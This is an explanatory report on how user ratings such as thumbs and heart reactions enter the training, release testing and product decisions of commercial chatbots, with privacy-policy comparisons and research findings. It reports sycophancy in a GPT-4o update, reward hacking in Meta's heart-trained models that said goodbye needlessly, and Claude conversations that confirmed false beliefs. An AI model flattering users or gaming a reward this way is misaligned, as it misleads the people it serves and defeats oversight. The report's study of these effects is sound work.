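# How User Preference Signals Reach the Training of Commercial Language Models

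## How does user satisfaction become a change in a language model?

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta run chatbots on these models. Users leave signs of whether they liked a chatbot's answers when they tap a thumb or heart icon, choose between two answers, copy a passage, or come back the next day. A user signal is any such sign that a company records as evidence of satisfaction.

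A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and from its system prompt, the instructions that the company places before every conversation. A tap on a feedback button affects that behaviour only if someone turns it into a score that training is designed to increase, a statistic that determines which version the company releases, or a complaint that a team tries to resolve.

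### From text predictor to assistant

Developers first train a base model on a large body of text. This model continues the text it is given and has not been trained specifically to answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, given a line to complete about who was US president in 2006, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. A model with further training answered in two sentences and stopped.

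That further training is called post-training. OpenAI describes its version plainly in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025 after the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a base model and first trains it to imitate ideal responses written by humans or existing models. In this stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the task is still to predict the next word, but the text now consists of good answers to questions.

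Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates each one, and an update to the weights makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The model learns only from these ratings at this stage, without being shown an ideal answer.

OpenAI lists several criteria for the grade: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (the document that sets out how its models should behave), and "do users like them". The company added that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. User approval is therefore only part of the grade, alongside scores from paid raters, other AI models acting as judges, or automatic checks of mathematics and code.

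An experiment at Meta illustrates how much the weights matter. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training three versions of a Llama model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on the heart reactions that the model could expect from users was 0 in one version, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third.

Take two invented answers, equally safe. Answer A scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for expected hearts, while B scores 0.8 and 0.9. With a heart weight of 0.1, A wins by 0.72 to 0.65. At 0.3, B wins by 0.83 to 0.76, and training now favours the less helpful answer. (Meta ran each reward on its own set of prompts and did not add up three scores for every answer, so in the real experiment this contest played out over the whole training run.)

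Post-training has grown considerably since OpenAI set the pattern in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. By Lambert's account, that recipe needed about 10,000 example answers, human comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. By 2026, leading labs were running many rounds of training, putting substantial resources into reinforcement learning with problems that a computer can check, and in several cases training around ten specialist models before merging their skills into one. They still train on preferences, which Lambert says contributes mostly to style (tone, format and other qualities that are hard to write down) and less to ability.

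### Turning judgments into scores

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model writes during training, and there can be millions of them. People cannot rate that many answers quickly enough, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer, and use its predictions as the scores. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing the part that outputs words with a part that outputs a single number.

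The usual raw material is pairwise comparisons: somebody sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians have used for such contests since 1952, connects the picks to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.22), or about 82%.

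During training, the developers know people's choices but not the scores, so they adjust the reward model until the formula gives those choices a high probability. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.2 if the person picked A and 1.7 if the person picked B, so a surprising choice changes the reward model much more than an expected one.

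The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten to both does not change the result. A score from such a model therefore shows how an answer compares with others, not how good it is on a fixed scale. Lambert points out that the winning answer in a comparison may be incorrect and only less wrong than the other.

A thumb or a heart is a different kind of evidence, because the user saw one answer and there is nothing to subtract. Developers then treat the rating as a yes/no event and have the reward model estimate its probability directly:

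P(positive rating) = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

The score s applies to a single answer in its conversation. A score of 0 means an even chance of a positive rating, and a score of −2 means about a 12% chance. Han and colleagues built their heart predictor this way, counting an answer as 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it did not. A good reply therefore counted as 0 if the user read it and moved on without giving a heart.

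When people rate single answers instead of comparing two, their ratings can reflect the topic as well as the quality of the answer. A comparison cancels out whatever affects both answers equally. For example, if people are more generous when they talk about their pets, both answers about a pet benefit equally. A yes/no rating includes that generosity, so a reward model can predict ratings fairly well from the topic alone. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem if it only ranks answers to the same prompt against each other, but a reward model that has learned mostly about topics will still be poor at identifying which of those answers is better.

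### The penalty for drifting

A reward model is an approximation, and it is least reliable on text unlike anything in its training data. If a developer simply maximised its score, the language model could wander off into exactly such text. Lambert lists repeated phrases, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters among the results. The standard remedy is to charge the model for moving away from where it started:

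average reward − β × drift

The drift term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed earlier version. In practice, the developer takes an answer the model has just written and compares its probability under the current model with its probability under the earlier version. If the answer has become 100 times more likely, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6β. If β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.46 reward points, and the answer's reward must exceed that to be worth it.

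If training ran to its optimum, it would multiply each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and then rescale the results to add up to one. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward one point higher. That answer would end up about seven times as likely as the other with β at 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely with β at 0.1.

Real training runs stop short of this, but the formula is a good guide to what a user signal can do. The signal multiplies how often the model does things it already does. If the starting model shows a behaviour in one answer out of a million, a one-point advantage at the stricter setting raises that to only about seven in a million. Warm closing lines and compliments to the user are far less rare to begin with, so even a modest reward can make them common.

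The penalty limits how far the model moves from the fixed earlier version, so it penalizes a shift towards accuracy as much as an equal shift towards flattery. Lambert notes that the fixed version can itself be the product of a previous round of reinforcement learning. If a company works this way, the penalty starts from zero each round, and small shifts can add up over several updates even though each stayed within its limit.

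### Three routes into a model

One way a user signal can reach a language model, described above, is as part of the reward. The signal trains a reward model, which grades the language model's answers, and those grades change the language model's weights.

Developers can give user signals a smaller role within this route. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on the repeated retraining of a chat model in production, built predictors of thumbs-up ratings and of whether a user would continue the conversation. It judged both too easy to exploit as direct rewards, so it used them as extra scores in rejection sampling, a procedure in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and is then trained on the best-ranked. User signals still affected the model's weights by influencing which answers it learned to copy.

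A signal can also serve as a release gate, a measurement that decides whether a finished candidate ships. Before a launch, OpenAI A/B tests a candidate with a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. The weights are already fixed by then, so the company can ship the candidate or hold it back. Han and colleagues proposed a gate that needs no live users. A company would run the candidate on a fixed set of prompts, score the answers with the heart predictor, and block any release that would lower the average score. They wanted to use this gate alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mainly measure positive tone.

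The remaining route is through developers' decisions. A signal becomes a target when people at the company see a number or a set of complaints and decide to collect different training data, change the mix of rewards or rewrite the system prompt. Lambert uses the field's term "hillclimbing" for improving a model step by step against a chosen set of evaluations, and he observes that questions that begin as product questions quickly become questions about training. Developers can respond quickly. When feedback on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o turned bad, OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday night, before it had begun to restore the old model. Dissatisfaction can also change the product without any retraining. According to TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity*, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for a few months to pacify users who found its successor, GPT-5,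 robotic.

### One thumbs-down, followed three ways

Suppose a man pastes a cover letter into a chatbot and asks whether it is ready to send. The chatbot lists four weaknesses. He taps thumbs-down and closes the window.

If the company uses ratings in the reward, it stores a thumbs-down as the label 0, along with the conversation and the answer. On ChatGPT, a rating submits the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Suppose the reward model had predicted a thumbs-up with probability 0.6. Training lowers its score for this answer in proportion to the gap between 0.6 and 0. If it had predicted only 0.05, the thumbs-down would hardly have changed the score.

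One tap has almost no effect among hundreds of thousands. But if blunt criticism of people's writing often earns a thumbs-down, the reward model learns to score blunt criticism low everywhere. The chatbot then generates gentler and harsher replies to thousands of other prompts, and the updates make the gentle ones more likely, even when a letter really does have four weaknesses. The man never explained what had annoyed him. It could have been the tone, the length, or a "correction" to a sentence that was fine. The reward model learns to rely on whichever feature best predicts the label across all users.

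Suppose instead that the company had randomly placed him in the group testing a new candidate. His tap would then only add one to a count, so the letter would no longer matter. If the candidate gets 1,300 thumbs-downs per 100,000 answers and the current model gets 1,100, the gap is too large to be due to chance, and the company may well hold the candidate back. It accepts or rejects all of a candidate's changes together, so rejecting one that was harsher about letters but better at chemistry would also discard the improvement in chemistry.

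When user satisfaction serves as a target, a thumbs-down might end up in a sample that an analyst reads. If she notices several complaints about harsh feedback on writing, her team might add a line to the system prompt or order example answers that begin with what works in a draft. Because a person interprets the signal, she could also notice that the real fault was the mistaken correction. That safeguard is much weaker if the team's goal is to lower the thumbs-down rate by the end of the quarter.

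### Why the route matters

The reward route applies by far the most pressure. Han and colleagues trained for roughly 10,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and four answers per prompt, so a single run produced about five million graded answers, shared among the three rewards. Over that many attempts, a model can find almost any pattern that raises the score, including some that no developer had thought of. The A/B test that followed compared three models and could select only behaviour that at least one of them already had.

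The effects of release gates add up over time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and each combined many small changes that the company had first tested separately. If each new candidate builds on the last winner, many small choices can change a model a fair amount, though more slowly than a single training run can.

A gate is also a weak check on a reward that uses the same signal. If reinforcement learning has trained a model to please users who give thumbs ratings, the model will tend to pass an A/B test that counts those ratings, so detecting this kind of fault requires a gate that measures something else.

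Users and outside researchers usually cannot tell how a company uses the feedback from a given button. When ChatGPT shows someone two answers and asks for a choice, the choice may go into training or may only be used to compare models. Lambert writes that this depends on the application. Company statements can also be vague. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the April 2025 update, OpenAI said only that thumbs feedback helps teach its models how to apply the Model Spec. That could mean the feedback serves as a reward, a filter on training examples or a guide for staff. Later that week, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

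## Whose conversations and ratings reach training?

Companies rarely explain what a particular feedback button does, but they state in privacy policies and help pages whose conversations they may train on. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared 28 such documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence was weakest for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the team relied on a notice in the chat window.

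Anthropic was the last of the six to adopt this default. Its earlier policy was to train on conversations with its chatbot Claude only if the user had explicitly opted in. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, Anthropic said it was giving users a choice. Existing users had until 8 October to choose, and after that they could not continue without picking a setting. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, and King and colleagues called this a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are fair, because Anthropic asked all users to choose, but under the new terms it may train on the chats of anyone who does not switch the setting off. The change applied to new chats and to old ones that a user reopened.

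### The rules for consumers

The table compares seven consumer products. Its entries come mainly from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and similar pages from Meta, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub. The entry for xAI's chatbot Grok reflects the company's May 2025 rules (xAI, 2025). The storage entries for ChatGPT and Meta AI follow King and colleagues, who also used policies from that month.

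| Product | How to stop training on chats | Storage time | What a rating gives the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Free, Plus, Pro) | Turn off a setting | No fixed limit | The whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
| Claude (Free, Pro, Max) | Turn off a setting | Up to 5 years with training on, 30 days with it off | The whole conversation, for up to 5 years |
| Gemini | Turn off "Keep activity" | 18 months by default, 72 hours with the setting off | The last 24 hours of chats, even after an opt-out |
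| Meta AI | No general opt-out; objection form in the EU | No fixed limit | No rule stated |
| Microsoft Copilot | Turn off a setting | 18 months by default | No rule stated |
| GitHub Copilot (Free, Pro, Pro+) | Turn off a setting | No period stated | Nothing for training after an opt-out |
| Grok | Turn off a setting | Until the user deletes the chat | The feedback, even after an opt-out |

Meta gives users the least control. The fact-checking site PolitiFact reported in November 2025 that people could not opt out. Europeans have more say. Meta announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train on their questions to Meta AI and send them a link to an objection form.

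On ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, rating an answer overrides a user's earlier refusal to let their chats be used for training. Rated conversations therefore include some from people whose other chats never reach training. But users seldom rate anything, so rated conversations must be a small part of what consumers contribute.

People who turn training off may still affect a model through the other two routes for user signals, release gates and developers' decisions. Until someone deletes their Google account, Google keeps information about how often they use Gemini. Microsoft says its training opt-out does not stop it from using conversations for other product improvements. Someone who has opted out can therefore still appear in the statistics a company consults before releasing a model.

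Opting out can also remove features. With the Keep activity setting off, Gemini cannot connect to Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Google Docs, or use a remote browser to carry out tasks. People who want an assistant that can work with their email have to leave the setting on, so Google's training data probably contains more of their conversations than it would if they could opt out and keep these features.

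The companies also have different policies on teenagers. In King and colleagues' comparison, Anthropic did not accept users under 18, and Microsoft accepted them but did not train on their chats. Google trained on data from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from 13 and described no separate treatment for teenagers, so the researchers inferred that all three probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. OpenAI now lets a parent or guardian control the setting on a linked teen account.

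### Business customers mostly stay out

Unlike consumers' data, organisations' data is excluded from training by default. OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare unless the customer agrees. The same rule applies to its API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software. Anthropic excludes Claude for Work and its API, including when customers use the API through Amazon's or Google's cloud service. GitHub excludes its Business and Enterprise plans, and xAI makes a similar promise to its business customers. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system because organisations get by default a level of privacy that consumers have to request, if they can get it at all.

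Ratings are a small exception to this rule. When a user clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation and may train on it, according to the commercial version of its *Is my data used for model training?*. An employee can therefore submit a work conversation that the employer's contract would otherwise have kept out of training. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can disable the buttons. By contrast, OpenAI shows API customers a thumbs-down button in the Playground, its page for trying out models, only if their organisation has enabled feedback sharing.

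By default, someone on a free plan who chats for an hour every evening contributes far more to training than a bank that buys 10,000 subscriptions, which contributes almost nothing. The bank can instead complain to an account manager, ask for a feature or take its business elsewhere. A few large customers can have a lot of influence this way, but staff at the AI company interpret what they want and decide how to respond. Consumers' conversations go into training in bulk, and unless the developer reweights them, a free user's conversation counts as much as a subscriber's.

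Developers partly make up for the missing business data by commissioning or borrowing examples of professional work. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure required by EU law, reports that the company worked with experienced professionals to create data representing "real-world knowledge work". GitHub spent about a year adding data from employees of its parent company, Microsoft, before it began training on customers' sessions in April 2026. It reported that programmers accepted more of its suggestions in several programming languages after it added the Microsoft data, but it gave no figures.

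Some professional work also reaches training through personal accounts. Anthropic's consumer terms cover Claude Code, its coding assistant, when someone uses it with a Pro or Max plan, and OpenAI may train on tasks from individual users of Codex, its coding assistant. Freelancers and people who pay for their own tools are therefore probably better represented than the staff of large firms.

### Users are one grader among several

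A company can train on a conversation without considering whether the user was satisfied. Trained reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats for Google. They judge whether the responses were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later answers. These judgments come from paid reviewers rather than users, so a reviewer might reject an answer that the user liked.

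Paid raters can also grade answers for reinforcement learning. In a notice on model training first issued in December 2024, Anthropic described having the model write several responses to a prompt and human reviewers evaluate them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Raters with written criteria have been told to look for errors that users might never notice, but they have their own tastes and blind spots.

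Developers can give the same job to another language model. They give this AI judge the prompt, the answer, and either written principles or a rubric, which is a list of points for one task. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might award three points for advising emergency care and two for asking when the pain began, and deduct one for false reassurance. An answer that did all three would earn four points out of five, or 0.8. Users' approval affects this score only if the person who wrote the principles or rubric included it, or if the judge learned users' tastes in its own training.

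Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the model's answer, for example by comparing its solution to an equation with the known one or by running tests on its code. The score might be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and a friendly explanation does not raise it. The growth of this kind of training is one reason user signals now affect a model's style more than its ability.

Users' preferences can nonetheless reach training through text that no user wrote. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate synthetic data for training GPT-6 Astra. If ratings had given one of those models a habit of praising the user, its output could pass some of that habit on to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI filters its training data, but the summary doesn't report a measurement of this effect. An opt-out comes too late to prevent this transfer. Anthropic tells users who turn training off that their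 data will remain in models already trained and in training runs already under way.

### The missing proportions

This evidence does not show how much of a current model's training depends on users. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content on a standard template. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirms that it may train on text, images, video and audio from interactions with ChatGPT and Codex. It also reports using more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text overall, but does not say how many came from users, hired professionals or other models.

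The template does not include that breakdown. Its section on user data has boxes for whether the developer used any, which products it came from and what media it included, but none for the amount. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the template requires different levels of detail for different sources to protect trade secrets.

Disclosures under a California law are no more precise. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists users, human trainers, researchers and synthetic data among the company's sources but gives no proportions. The business news site PYMNTS compared OpenAI's first filing with Anthropic's and found that both relied on general categories and named no specific datasets. Meta says it trains on "trillions of tokens", mostly without labels, and that the labels it does use might include human ratings, but it does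 not say whose.

Privacy policies can also leave out a source of training data that a company uses. King and colleagues found that only Anthropic and Google clearly listed user feedback among their sources. They recorded "Not Specified" for OpenAI, although OpenAI had used thumbs ratings as part of the reward for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

Outside researchers have tried to put pressure on developers by grading their EU summaries. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries the lab found and 46 models for which it found none but believes the law requires one. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) is the peer-reviewed version of the work. GPT-6 Astra received a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received a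 C and a D+. Pleias, a small developer, received an A+ on both. Even a summary with top grades would not show how a model's rewards were mixed, because the template covers the content of the training data and has no section on how the developer scored answers.

A published percentage could also mislead, depending on what it measured. Ratings are a tiny amount of data compared with trillions of tokens of text, but reinforcement learning responds to differences between answers, and a signal with a small weight can account for all of the difference. Suppose a developer gives a weight of 0.9 to passing a set of tests and 0.1 to predicted user approval. The model writes four programs, and all of them pass. Their approval scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so their total rewards are 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98. Because the tests add the same 0.9 to each total, training favours the program with the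 highest predicted approval.

Some common training methods then divide each answer's distance from the group average by the spread of the group's scores. The best-liked program scores about 1.3 standard deviations above the average, the same as if approval were the entire reward. If one of the four had failed the tests, its total would have been below 0.1, and the test result would have mattered far more than approval. As models improve and fail fewer tests, user approval will decide more of these comparisons without any change in its official weight, unless the developer drops the tasks the model has already mastered.

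## What does a model learn from thumbs and heart reactions?

A user signal can change what training favours even when its weight is small. The most detailed public evidence of this comes from Meta's experiment with heart reactions. Han and colleagues reported far more numbers, including results from real users of the heart-trained models, than OpenAI did about its thumbs reward for GPT-4o.

### Learning from one message in a thousand

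A user of the Meta AI chatbot gives a heart by pressing and holding a reply, then picking the heart from a menu. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one. The chatbot's team preferred hearts to thumbs because hearts were plentiful enough at Meta's scale, clearly positive, and more closely linked to whether people came back.

To test that link, the team looked at people's first day on Meta AI and checked whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. The odds of returning (the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning) were 8% higher for each ten-percentage-point increase in a user's rate of heart reactions. For the same increase in the thumbs-up rate, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were 7% lower. The analysis adjusted for how many prompts people sent that day and how often they generated images.

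These links are weak. If 20% of users normally returned, 8% higher odds would raise that to 21.3%. An increase of ten percentage points is also very large for a reaction that appears on one message in a thousand. People who give hearts on their first day may also already like chatbots. If so, getting other users to give hearts would not make them return.

For the heart predictor, the team collected a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts. At the natural rate, a million messages would include only about 1,000 hearts, and a predictor could be right 99.9% of the time by always guessing "no heart". Raising the share of hearts to 10% gave the predictor more to learn from. This inflates the predicted odds of a heart roughly 110-fold for every reply alike, so it should not change which reply ranks higher.

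Given one message with a heart and one without, the finished predictor ranked the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Some of that accuracy probably came from cues in the conversation rather than in the reply, and those cues don't help distinguish between two replies to the same prompt.

Han and colleagues tested whether single ratings can teach a model to pick the better of two answers, using a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers. They kept one answer from each pair at random and labelled it 1 if the rater had preferred it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single answers was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs. However, this was an easier problem than learning from hearts, because every 0 came from somebody who had read both answers and rejected that one, while a 0 in the heart data usually came from somebody who had expressed no opinion.

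Han and colleagues also read through the data to see what the predictor had learned. People had given hearts to encouraging messages, pleasant endings, and factual answers that they apparently believed. The predictor gave high scores to emotional, empathetic language and to farewells, but it did poorly at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. This is unsurprising, because users often cannot tell whether a reply is true. The team concluded that the predictor was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

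It also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom reward a chatbot for turning them down. Filtering such cases out of the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so the team left them in and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the low scores.

### Twenty-eight more hearts

Meta then ran a live A/B test of the three versions, with at least a million prompts in each group. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a heart weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

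| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Average predicted chance of a heart (inflated) | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

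The 28% rise is an increase from 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is 19 to 37 hearts at the stronger weight and about 1 to 19 at the milder one. Han and colleagues calculated both intervals as if every prompt were independent, but one person can send many prompts, so the true intervals are probably wider. The rise at the stronger weight is still convincing, but the one at the milder weight could be due to chance.

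Helpfulness scores fell by 4% (0.07 points) at the milder weight and by 16% (0.25 points) at the stronger one. The percentages are hard to interpret because the scores have no natural zero, so only the differences between them are meaningful. If the scores are on the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula, paid raters would prefer the original model's answer about 52% of the time at the milder weight and about 56% at the stronger one. The harm was therefore moderate, though these figures are based on a reward model's predictions and Meta reported no new human ratings.

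The most visible change was in personality. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length stayed within 2% of the original. The models also began to say goodbye too often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a conversation they had enjoyed. Adding a farewell was easier than making the conversation enjoyable. In one of Meta's examples, the user said hello, and the reply the heart predictor favoured said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye each time.

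Both heart-trained versions also ended about half as many replies with a question, such as an offer of further help. A question keeps the conversation going, and users tend to give hearts when it is over.

The farewells are a clear case of reward hacking, but they explain little of the rise in hearts. At the stronger weight, an extra 2.1% of messages contained "bye". Even if each farewell doubled a message's chance of a heart, they would account for only about two of the 28 percentage points. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer tone, and it is debatable whether that counts as reward hacking. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where warmth is a large part of what people want. But the same model also helps people with tax forms, and a cheerful tone is little use to them if the answers get worse.

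Han and colleagues thought the milder version struck a healthy balance. For future work, they suggested rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply already scored well on helpfulness, which should let the model say goodbye at the end of a conversation but not on every turn.

Meta's strongest evidence for the predictor comes from ten earlier models, whose average predicted scores on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the live change in hearts. With only ten models, the plausible range is roughly 0.80 to 0.99, which is still high. But Meta had not trained any of the ten to get hearts. Once a model trains against a predictor, it can learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes, and the live test shows some sign of this. The predictor ranked the three versions correctly, but predicted scores rose by 18% and 33%, while the real increases were 9.7% and 28%.

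These results show that Meta could predict and increase hearts, but they do not show whether users became more satisfied. The team did not report whether people who used the heart-trained models came back more often, and it warned that the goodbyes might please users at the time but reduce long-term use.

Meta's experience with its social chatbots was also mixed. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the team used thumbs-up and continuation predictors to help choose training examples, but tried and dropped predictors for hearts, thumbs-down and written feedback. User signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering, so the team based the main reward on the judgments of trained annotators, which it could select and check more carefully.

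### Why most people never rate anything

When a user gives no rating, a company cannot tell whether they were satisfied, annoyed, in a hurry or unaware of the button. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) worked with the online marketplace eBay to study why users don't leave ratings. They inspected 40 AI products, eight of which had no feedback tool, asked 24 eBay employees to assess some of the tools, and watched 13 eBay users try a prototype.

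Users had little to gain from giving feedback. Feedback forms often included a promise to improve the model, which benefits the company, and some participants doubted that anyone would read their comments or fix the problem. Many buttons were also hard to find, particularly those that appear only after a long press, such as Meta's heart. People who found the thumbs disagreed about whether they were rating the latest answer or the whole feature.

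Some participants who imagined a serious problem, such as harmful output, first looked for a "report" option or customer support because they thought the thumbs were just a vote. Thumbs data may therefore underrepresent a chatbot's worst failures unless the company merges it with reports sent elsewhere. The products also asked for negative feedback more often, or in more detail, than positive feedback, so the balance of positive and negative comments partly reflects the design of the form.

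The interviews are better evidence of what puts people off than of how often it happens. Participants reacted to invented scenarios, all used eBay, and the youngest was 36. eBay also funded the research and employs two of the four authors.

An earlier survey suggests that people who rate differ from the general public. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. More than three-quarters were under 35, and 63% were men. The survey cannot show how much raters differ from the public, because the researchers recruited partly through forums for AI enthusiasts and screened other participants for having given feedback, so the sample may be more skewed than the ratings.

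Collecting more ratings reduces noise but doesn't correct the bias that arises when some users react more often than others. Suppose half of a chatbot's users like warm answers and half like blunt ones. The first group gives hearts to three in every thousand answers it likes, and the second to one in every thousand. Three-quarters of the hearts will go to warm answers, whether the company collects a thousand hearts or a million. A reward model trained on them would favor warm answers even though users are evenly split.

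Cooper and Zafiroglu also blame the format. They argue that the thumbs and comment box encourage quick judgments of performance from one person at a time and leave users no room to discuss what a chatbot ought to do. But the form they studied let users give reasons, which a heart reaction does not, and reasons can make a rating much more useful. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, OpenAI combined answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual with other labelled comparisons to train reward models for GPT-4, which made things up less often than GPT-3.5. A thumbs-down can therefore help select for accuracy if the user spots the error and says so.

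### What an instant rating misses

Even a conscientious user rates an answer before finding out how well it worked and without seeing what a different assistant would have produced. An experiment at Microsoft Research shows how much this can matter. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) asked 297 people to write two professional briefs with GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working at a client's company.

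About half the participants used an ordinary chat window beside a document. The others also had to plan before the AI wrote a draft, but only for their first brief. The software asked them who the reader was, what that reader should do and how to divide up the task, then offered options based on their answers. Both groups used the same language model.

The planners wrote better briefs, though an AI judge scored theirs only 0.089 points higher on a four-point scale. Human raters, who scored 107 of the 594 briefs, found a larger gap of 0.44 points. Yet the planners rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control and reported a heavier mental load. On the second brief, when nobody had the planning tool, they still wrote slightly better than the others and took no longer.

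The low ratings were partly reasonable, because planning had stretched the first task from 16 minutes to 28 and someone might prefer a slightly worse brief that took less time. But participants had felt the extra effort and could not see the worse brief they would have written without planning, so their ratings probably reflected the effort more than the benefit. Kewenig and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, but a company that did might end up with an assistant that started drafting at once and asked fewer useful questions. Meta's models trained on heart reactions did ask fewer questions, although the count included routine offers of more help.

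Ratings can also penalise an assistant for keeping to its answers when users disagree. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with several sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers on a test of factual knowledge, a version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% without special instructions. About 400 people then discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of the versions. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and the final emails written with it were neither significantly better nor worse.

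Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on a separate test, so the answers their participants marked down were not necessarily more accurate. The participants may just have disliked the pushback. Two other versions, instructed to be agreeable or flattering, did not get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary model. This suggests that ratings may discourage a model from challenging people without encouraging it to flatter them more, at least when it already agrees with users as often as this one did.

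Bad answers can do more harm when people ask a chatbot how to run their lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied "disempowerment" in conversations with Anthropic's Claude, meaning that a conversation leads someone to believe something false, make a value judgment that is not really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly used AI classifiers to look for the potential for such harm. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's belief that government agencies were persecuting them. In others, it called a partner "toxic" and told the user to leave, or wrote romantic messages that the user appeared to send word for word.

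Severe cases were rare. The most common type, the potential to distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of potential harm, users gave a thumbs-up to a higher share of the moderate and severe cases than of rated interactions in general.

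Ratings were also above average when there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief. They were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or adopted its judgment against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and then complained with words such as "it wasn't me". Ratings can therefore reflect harm that users recognise while still talking to the chatbot. They miss the regret of someone who gives the draft a thumbs-up, sends it and never returns to the conversation, and users who still believe something false have no reason to complain.

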